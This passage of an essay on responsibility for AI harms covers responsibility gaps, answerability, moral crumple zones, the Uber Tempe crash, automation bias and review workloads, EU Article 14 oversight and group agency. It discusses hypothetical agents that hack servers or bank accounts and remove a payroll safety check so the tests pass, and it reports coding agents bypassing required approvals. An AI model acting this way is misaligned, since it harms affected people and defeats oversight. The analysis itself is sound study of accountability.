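Something similar happened in English law without any AI. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), Smith drove off with stolen goods in his car while a policeman was clinging to it, and the policeman fell off and died. The House of Lords held that a jury could convict Smith of murder based on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, whatever he had in mind. After much criticism, Parliament provided in the Criminal Justice Act 1967 that juries need not infer intention just because a result was natural and probable. They must consider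 all the evidence about what the defendant actually intended or foresaw.

Mukherjee and Chang could reply that their framework is only a way of gathering evidence, so a jury could still believe Alice. That is a good reply if courts use the framework that way, but a measure designed as a proxy for intent could easily end up replacing it. It would be safer to use objective standards to decide who compensates Z, and to require proof of a person's own state of mind before convicting anyone of an intentional crime. Y might then have to pay for the break-in even if nobody was guilty of hacking. If lawmakers want to punish companies that knowingly release dangerous agents, they can create an offence of doing so recklessly. That would describe what the engineer did wrong much better than saying that she hacked into Z.

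## Is anyone to blame when no person chose or foresaw the act?

Under strict liability, a court can make Y pay for the break-in without deciding whether anyone did something wrong, so Z's owners may still want to know. If neither Alice nor anyone at Y or the developer chose or foresaw the break-in, perhaps nobody deserves blame for it.

### Control and knowledge

The argument about AI concerns two of the conditions for moral responsibility. The *control condition* requires that a person could have chosen otherwise, and the *knowledge condition* requires that they were not excusably ignorant. Both go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which excuses people for what they do under force or through ignorance. For example, a sailor lacks control when a gale drives his boat into someone's jetty, and a nurse lacks knowledge when she gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled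 the bottle.

But ignorance doesn't always excuse people. Aristotle notes that lawmakers punish a drunk man for what he does in ignorance, because he could have stayed sober. Much of the argument about AI is about whether the people who build and release agents are more like the nurse or the drunk man.

### Losing control to a machine that learns

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines now do some things for which nobody meets these conditions. His argument has six steps:

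1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and this requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer has this control and passes it to the operator by explaining how the machine works. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
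4. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so its makers can't remove every error in advance.
5. People often can't supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
6. Therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible for some of the things it does.

Matthias thinks we can't do without machines that learn, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child.

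This argument applies only partly to Alice's assistant. Unlike the lift's maker, Y could test the same model that would later be used, because the model's weights don't change while it works. But Matthias also stresses that nobody can read a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it, and no set of tests could include every website and every outage.

The weakest step is the claim that responsibility requires being able to predict the particular act. We often blame people for harms they could predict only statistically. A drunk driver, for example, doesn't know whether he will hit anyone. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing how most lifts perform doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make a mistake. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without warning people of its dangers. He calls this a different point, but it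 may be the most important one in Alice's case.

### An atrocity without a culprit

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has made no targeting error and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A person who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

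Sparrow thinks the *programmers* are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

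The *commanding officer* took a risk by sending the aircraft, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons. But an artillery shell doesn't choose its target, and if the aircraft really does, the officer would take the blame for a decision she didn't control.

Sparrow also argues that we can't blame the machine, because we can blame only what we could punish, and we can punish only something that can suffer.

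He concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. His argument is similar to Matthias's, but his practical conclusion is the opposite.

Sparrow relies on the principle that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This can't be right in general, because a man who hires a killer is guilty of murder even though the killer makes his own decisions. Sparrow could reply that the client wanted the victim dead, whereas the officer didn't want a massacre. But his own comparison with child soldiers creates a problem for this reply. He says that children in an army are autonomous enough to escape their commander's control but not enough to be morally responsible, and he expects machines to be in the same position. Yet if a commander sends armed children into a village and they kill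 civilians, his lack of control over them seems to be part of what he did wrong.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for an answer in the military chain of command, where people at different levels are responsible for different decisions. For example, an officer might decide to send the aircraft to a place where enemy soldiers are surrendering, even though she doesn't choose its target. Similarly, someone at Y decided to give the assistant access to a whole computer.

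Sparrow's argument is also weaker for Alice's assistant than for his aircraft. He describes a fully autonomous agent as one that acts on ends it has in some sense chosen, but the assistant was pursuing Alice's ends.

### More than one gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four problems, and that Matthias discusses only one of them, the gap in culpability. The last column applies their definitions to Alice's case.

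| Gap | What is missing | Does Alice's case show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Only if Y and the developer took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions, and the reasons behind them, to others | Yes, because neither Alice nor Y can fully explain the break-in |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions to citizens | No, because no public body took part |
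| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Probably, if Y thought that a prompt and a warning were enough |

The gap in moral accountability is the clearest of these in Alice's case. Y can show Z the assistant's log, but the log may not record what caused the break-in. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to a patient because she reached it with an opaque AI system. AI agents could make her position worse. Ranisch and Salloch discuss a hypothetical patient with pelvic pain whose care is divided among a network of agents, including agents for radiology, surgery and scheduling. When one agent's output becomes another's input, errors can build up, and the doctor may not be able to say where they started.

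If a city used Alice's assistant to process welfare claims, there could also be a gap in public accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes private contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain failures in the benefit systems of some American states.

A gap in active responsibility can exist before anything goes wrong. Cheong and colleagues point out that a coding agent that adds a feature also determines how long the feature keeps people's data and whether a new screen works with a screen reader. If a developer approves the code without noticing these choices, nobody may have made them deliberately. We can still say who should have noticed them. Cheong and colleagues advise teams to decide beforehand which choices an agent must refer to a person.

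In "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016), the philosopher John Danaher describes a *retribution gap*, in which people want to see someone punished but no one deserves it. He worries that they will find a scapegoat. Alice's case fits this description only partly. People who lost money can be angry with the identity thieves, who chose to steal it. Z has no one like that to blame for its longer outage, and might demand that Y dismiss whichever engineer approved the release.

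### Choosing to take the risk

The most direct reply to Matthias is that releasing an unpredictable system is itself a choice. Y controlled whether to release the assistant. Y didn't know the assistant would break into Z's servers, but it had warned customers about unexpected actions, so it knew something might go wrong. If Y could easily have built a barrier that made the assistant wait for Alice, it is to blame for not building one.

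Now suppose everyone took reasonable care. Before the release, Y ran 100,000 realistic test errands without a break-in, paid outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, and blocked every hacking technique they knew. The developer was just as careful. The assistant then got into Z's servers through a weakness nobody had discovered.

Y still couldn't claim that a break-in was unthinkable. If the tests were independent and typical of real use, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 100,000 (at 95% confidence). With ten million errands a year, that would mean up to about 300 break-ins. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company can foresee that its product may do harm even if it can't foresee any particular case.

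But knowingly taking a small risk isn't always wrong. Engineers know that bridges occasionally collapse, and we don't blame them for a collapse if they took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's use of this comparison to defend AI. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for some failures, but they don't consider this a moral problem if the makers have kept the risk as low as the technology allows, both overall and for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, whereas the dispute over AI is about what counts as reasonable care.

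We can therefore use the argument about release to blame someone only if the release was unreasonable. If everyone was careful, nobody is to blame, but this is a responsibility gap only if blame still seems called for. Someone who regards the assistant as a tool can treat the break-in as an accident, like the collapse of a well-built bridge, but not everyone will accept that, because some will think the assistant acted wrongly even though nobody is guilty. So whether there is a gap depends partly on whether the assistant is an agent.

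Peter Königs, in "Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?" (2022), asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain when they occur and why we should worry about them. The careful version of Alice's case supports him on both points. It looks like a crime but is otherwise hard to distinguish from other accidents. It also avoids some of the harms that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci associate with gaps in culpability. They fear that people who can escape blame will take less care, but here Y escapes blame only because it took care. They also fear that victims will go without compensation, which strict liability could provide. The remaining harm is that Z's owners may feel wronged and have nobody to resent.

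### Answering without being at fault

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. After a careful release, for example, Y could still explain itself to Z and retrain the assistant. These responses are worthwhile, but they don't show that anyone deserves blame, because retraining the assistant isn't blaming it.

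Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He focuses on *answerability*, which means having to explain and justify one's conduct to others. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

He adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to call this bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. The child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best.

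In an AI version of the case, Carol designs the software for a driverless car and tests it rigorously, and Dan chooses the settings for a journey. An unexpected fault in the software and an unforeseen effect of Dan's settings both make the car speed up, and either would have been enough to cause the crash. Neither person is at fault. Kiener holds that each is fully answerable, because another cause doesn't excuse either of them.

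This view handles the careful version of Alice's case well. Y would owe Z an explanation, and "the AI did it" wouldn't be enough. It is less clear whether Alice is answerable. She was a cause of the break-in, but while drivers have a duty to guard against accidents, she may not have had a similar duty to guard against burglary by her assistant.

Kiener's view doesn't refute Matthias's, however, if Matthias is asking who deserves blame. The people who Kiener says have a duty to answer also may not have a good answer, so Y might still be unable to tell Z why the assistant broke in. Kiener acknowledges that so many answerable people are hard to deal with in practice. Z might have to question dozens of engineers and testers who each made a small contribution.

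People can also take on responsibility in advance. Y's chief executive could promise to resign if the assistant ever does serious harm, and it would then be fair to hold her to it. But her promise wouldn't make her blameworthy, just as offering to serve a stranger's prison sentence doesn't make someone guilty of the stranger's crime.

### Gaps worth having

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He is thinking of tragic choices, in which competing moral considerations can't all be satisfied. For example, a doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients may feel guilty for years, however well she chooses. She could ask a colleague to decide, but then the colleague would bear the burden. A machine could spare them both that burden, provided we accept that nobody is to blame for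 what it chooses.

This argument is most plausible when every option is defensible. Even then, people at the hospital remain responsible for deciding to use the machine and for the rules it follows. The argument gives us no reason to welcome a responsibility gap in Alice's case, because missing a popular class is not a tragedy and the assistant could have waited.

Companies have an interest in exaggerating how often nobody is to blame. Air Canada, for example, tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's answer. A crude version of the knowledge condition would reward companies for knowing less, as would the legal test of what a programmer knew, but Aristotle's drunk man shows why such ignorance is a poor excuse. Someone can also believe in responsibility gaps without excusing companies. Sparrow treats the gap as a reason not to use autonomous weapons, and if a company says nobody could be responsible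 for its product, that is a similar reason to keep the product off the market.

### Whom people blame in practice

Several experiments have examined how people assign blame when AI does harm. Those in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* use scenarios that resemble Alice's case. In the first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the losses and gave Henry 42. For blame, they gave the AI an average of 78 and Henry 45.

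Two further experiments, with about 160 people each, varied who chose what. The table shows the average blame ratings. The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings divided by how much that difference varied between participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| What happens | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
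| Henry asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| The AI asks for money and Henry chooses hacking | 94 | 25 | 1.80 |

When Henry or the AI asked the other only for money, participants put more blame on whichever of them chose to hack the bank. When one told the other to hack it, participants blamed Henry more, whether he gave or received the instruction. They also blamed Henry more for choosing to hack the bank (94) than they blamed the AI for the same choice (74).

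The third row somewhat supports Danaher's worry about scapegoats. In that version, Henry only told the AI that he had political plans and wanted to raise money for a campaign. Participants blamed him about as much as when he asked the AI to make money.

A fourth experiment, again with about 160 people, added the developer. In one version, Henry ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite tests showing it could attack banks. In the other, Henry asked only for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer an important cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of Henry, especially when he had asked only for money, but it had little effect on their ratings of the AI.

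The researchers say this conflicts with the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI has chosen the means. But the developer was at fault in both versions, and Matthias's argument is about cases in which nobody is at fault. A better test would describe a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution.

Even that experiment could show only whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves it. The fifth experiment, with another 160 people, gives a good reason to distinguish the two. It described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Henry had asked only for money, his average blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. He made the same request in both versions, so the number of components shouldn't affect how much blame he deserves.

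Results also vary between settings. In some earlier studies the researchers review, people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved. In one about farming, they blamed a robot less than a person or company that made the same decision. The new experiments used a single story about a bank, and all participants were from Britain or the United States.

Such findings are still useful to courts, because jurors may judge in the same way. If Z sued both Alice and Y, for example, Alice's lawyer might want to describe the assistant as a model, a harness and a set of tools, because jurors might then blame Alice less.

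## Does a supervising person keep control and responsibility?

Companies that worry about who will answer for an AI agent often put a person in charge of it. If that person approved the agent's action, or could have stopped it, there seems to be someone to blame and so no responsibility gap. Whether this works depends on what the person could actually do.

### Before, during or after the act

Suppose a firm sells payroll software and uses a coding agent to change it. An engineer called Ruth supervises the agent. If she *approves each step*, the agent runs a command only after she accepts it. People often call this keeping a human "in the loop". If she *watches with the power to stop it*, the agent carries on unless she intervenes, so her silence counts as consent even when she isn't at her desk. If she *reviews the work afterwards*, she can correct the code but can't take back an email the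 agent sent to customers.

Software firms often combine these. A programmer or an agent works on a separate copy of the code and then submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone can examine before it joins the main program. Ruth sees the agent's work only when it is finished, but before customers do.

This protects customers only if the agent has no other way to reach the live system. In incidents from 2026 that IMDA describes, coding agents acted without required approval or despite other safeguards. So a rule that the agent must ask first gives Ruth control only if something outside the model enforces it.

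### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have no idea what the button does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people demanded such control without defining it exactly.

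Their answer adapts a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people control their own actions. On this theory, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons and be the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors when someone outside needs help fails the first requirement, and a brainwashed man fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and set two conditions for controlling it.

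The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It concerns what the system would have done if things had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Its answers were right as long as the wolves were in snow and the huskies weren't, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

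Suppose Ruth's manager asks the coding agent to make the monthly payroll run faster, and the agent removes a step that looks for duplicate payments. The run is now faster, and every test passes. If another part of the program already catches duplicates, this is a good change. But whether the agent was tracking the firm's reasons depends on what it would have done if this step had been the only thing preventing double payments. If it would have removed the step anyway, it was responding only to speed, much as the classifier responded only to snow.

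*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains this kind of failure by distinguishing *proximal* reasons, such as an intention to send this draft now, from more distant and general ones. A system can respond perfectly to the proximal reasons and still fail to respond to the others. The payroll agent did what the manager asked, but he wanted a faster run only as a way to pay people correctly and on time.

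The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that same person responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineer who set up the agent knows that it sometimes removes safety checks, but assumes that the reviewers are responsible for catching this. Ruth knows that she is responsible for what she approves, but believes that the agent never touches safety checks. The condition fails because neither of them knows both things, although together they do.

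On this account, the person in control doesn't have to be present when the system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate lanes could keep a driverless car under control even if it can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the firm might give people more control by blocking the agent's access to the code that makes payments than by asking Ruth to read every change.

A system can also be under control while doing something terrible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, and they say that she is in control of it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports an opposing argument, that a system is under control only if it responds to good reasons, not just to whatever reasons the person in charge acts on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version is more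 useful for assigning blame, because the commander's control over the weapon is partly why she is guilty.

The tracking condition is hard to apply without moral judgement, because someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They think, for example, that a care robot should respond more reliably to signs of distress than a robot in a shop should.

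### The person nearest the machine

A company can keep a person in the loop without meeting either condition. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that such a person may be blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

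One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. No instrument directly showed them the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that later helped start the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors.

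In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They responded wrongly, and the plane crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, if the handover itself confuses the pilots, they are the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

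Elish doesn't think this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months looking for the cause and had faulted the manufacturer. The operators also had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form more easily soon after a dramatic accident, when the operator is visible and the causes are still unclear.

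The idea is a useful warning, but we can't use it to work out how much blame a particular operator deserves. The operators at Three Mile Island did shut off the pumps. To judge them, we need to know what they could have seen and done.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car's software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

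The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and that Uber hadn't programmed it to deal with people who cross outside a crosswalk. The emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

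Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. Fortune (2019) reported she was watching a video. According to Fox News, her lawyers later claimed that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber's employees while a television show played.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. Fortune adds that Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit that tested the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

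Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

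Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have seen what was happening by looking up, and she had a brake pedal. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so some blame seems fair. But Uber made a lapse more likely by giving one person the tedious job of watching a machine that usually worked without her intervention. It also made a lapse more dangerous by removing the colleague and the automatic braking that might have compensated for one. Elish's description fits the outcome better than it fits Vasquez's conduct, because only she faced criminal charges.

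### Why people stop checking

Uber could have expected its operators' attention to drift. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and followed its recommendations even when reliable instruments showed they were wrong. Elish cites further research showing that pilots become less aware of what is happening as automation increases, and that their skills decline when they don't use them.

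Requiring a person to approve each step may not prevent this, even though they must at least press a key. In Anthropic's figures, experienced users of its coding agent often let it run without approvals and interrupt it when they see a need.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

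| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't show how much the total number of pull requests grew. If all the figures start from the same period, the company had about nine times as many pull requests without any human review as before, and about two-thirds more with a written comment from a reviewer. People were therefore reviewing more overall, but far too little to keep up with the growth.

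Reviewers don't seem to have treated AI's code more casually than other code, and the shortage of attention affected both. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI's work were no less likely to get a human review and received slightly more comments.

It is less clear whether the software got worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed about the same, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. Reviewers may also have read a change carefully before approving it without comment. The study covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, so other companies' experiences may differ.

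*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public AI projects from 224 organisations, people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people produced much of it. For people running many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before they had such agents, so AI can't fully explain their low rate.

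AI can also help reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. The study found no evidence that this removes the difficulty of keeping up with more code. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary may also miss what the summary leaves out.

### What Article 14 requires

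The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or ignore that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

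These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Ruth's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that rejected job applicants probably would.

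Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action, so a company could comply by having someone watch the system. It specifies what overseers must be able to do but doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee. Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy if their workload forces them to rely on the machine.

### When a supervisor deserves blame

Suppose Ruth approves the payroll change, and thousands of employees receive their wages twice. Her name is on the approval, but we need to know more about her job to decide whether she is to blame.

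The supervising person needs enough *time*. If she has 50 pull requests to review in an eight-hour day, she has less than ten minutes for each. If they change the payroll code and each takes 40 minutes to check properly, she can check only 12 of them, and her approval of the other 38 is little more than a formality.

She also needs *information* about the change. If the agent described it as "performance improvements" and the missing check was one deleted line among thousands, she might reasonably have overlooked it. She would not have that excuse if the page opened with a warning that the change removed protection against duplicate payments.

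*Authority* means that her decision takes effect. If her manager can merge the change after she rejects it, she lacks authority, and he is responsible if he merges it. She must also have *a real chance to refuse*, which people with formal authority sometimes lack. An engineer who loses her bonus whenever she delays a release can still say no, but the firm penalizes her for doing her job properly.

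Supervisors shouldn't be able to use these conditions to excuse themselves too easily. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the view that a pilot must check before a flight, or have others check, that the aircraft will allow him to do his duty in an emergency. If he doesn't, he may be to blame for a crash he couldn't prevent once in the air. Ruth likewise has a duty to tell her manager that she can't check 50 pull requests a day. If she keeps quiet and keeps approving them, she shares the blame for the double payments. Her manager bears most of the blame if she tells him and he leaves her workload unchanged.

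## Can a company or a group of AI agents be the one that acts?

Ruth's hurried approval, her workload and the coding agent's change all helped cause the double payments. Some theorists would say that the whole arrangement acted, rather than any single part of it. Others would say that the firm acted, because a firm can have aims of its own. The same question arises about groups of AI agents.

### Action without a single actor

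In "On Technical Mediation" (1994), the sociologist Bruno Latour discusses the argument over whether guns kill people or people kill people. He thinks the actor is the person and the gun together. A gun in a drawer does nothing, but someone holding it can do things they couldn't do without it, and may form aims they wouldn't otherwise have. Latour thinks much of what we do is like this. Flying, for example, takes airports and ticket counters as well as aeroplanes.

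The anthropologist Lucy Suchman applies a similar idea to computers in *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007). In her view, people draw the line between person and machine when they build, use or describe a machine, rather than finding a line that already exists. She follows the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad in calling such a line a "cut". If we draw the cut around Alice's assistant, then the assistant broke into Z's servers, but if we draw it around Y and everything it runs, then Y broke into them.

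This view is useful for finding causes. An investigator who examines the whole arrangement, rather than only the coding agent, finds the vague summary, the 50 changes a day and the pressure on Ruth to approve them, as well as the one deleted line. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, similarly describe the behaviour of these systems as produced jointly by algorithms, data, company practices, regulations and social norms.

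Blame is harder to account for, because it has to be directed at someone in particular. Z's owners can demand an explanation from Y but not from an arrangement. The arrangement also includes Z's own maintenance schedule, so if the whole arrangement broke in, Z took part in the break-in against itself. Suchman partly answers this by saying that people and machines shape each other but contribute in different ways. That allows us to treat people differently from machines, but it doesn't tell us which people to blame.

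### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson would ask what each official did, knew and could have done. He rejects blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores how little that person may have known or controlled. He also rejects blaming the government as a whole, because that holds no individual responsible.

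Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, found the same problem in computing. In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), she points out that teams build software from parts that other teams and companies wrote, so there may be no single party that caused a failure. She describes three other barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Y's terms of use, which make Alice responsible for whatever the assistant does, are an example of the last barrier.

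When many people contribute to a harm, some of them may still be at fault. Several people at Y may each have been a little careless, and it is hard to find them and decide how much each contributed. In other cases, every contribution is innocent. For example, a thousand people might each ask an assistant to try a clinic's booking page every few seconds. One assistant doing this is harmless, but a thousand would shut the page down and prevent sick patients from getting appointments.

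In "Faultless Responsibility" (2016), Luciano Floridi proposes that, in such cases, everyone in the network who helped cause the harm is by default fully responsible, whatever they intended. He wants to give everyone a reason to change how the network behaves. That aim is sensible here, because a provider that expected to answer for the outage would limit how often its assistants could try the page. Floridi separates this kind of responsibility from fault. As an account of blame, the rule would be unfair, because none of the thousand users had reason to think they were doing anything harmful.

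### When a group disagrees with its members

Companies differ from the thousand users because they have ways of making decisions. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit say that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how it wants things to be, and the ability to act on the world when the two don't match. They argue that a well-organised group can meet these conditions, and that its attitudes may then differ from those of its members.

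Suppose a committee at Y will release an update only if the tests were realistic and the assistant did well in them.

| | Were the tests realistic? | Did the assistant do well? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carl | Yes | No | No |
| Mei | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. The committee accepts both conditions for releasing the update but rejects the release. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining answers, majority voting or otherwise, can always give a complete and consistent set if it allows members to hold any consistent views, counts all members equally and treats every question the same way.

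So the committee has to give something up. It could vote only on the two conditions and let the conclusion follow. It would then hold that Y should release the update, although two of its three members disagree. If there were three conditions and each member rejected a different one, the committee would favour a release that all three opposed. To find out what Y believes, we therefore need to know how Y makes decisions as well as what its staff think.

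List compares companies with AI systems because neither is a living thing and both may have beliefs and aims. They differ in their hardware, which is "social" for a company and electronic for an AI system. A follower of Dennett can accept both as agents because describing them as agents lets us predict what they do, as when economists treat firms as maximising profit. A realist can accept both if their internal organisation plays the role of beliefs and desires.

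The comparison shows that if we credit Y with aims, we can't consistently deny that its assistant could have any just because the assistant isn't alive. It doesn't show that either is a sophisticated agent. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that List and Pettit's standard example of an agent is a simple robot. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are intelligent agents partly because they fit Russell and Norvig's textbook definition. But a mousetrap also fits that definition. His better evidence is that corporations make plans and use their resources to carry them out.

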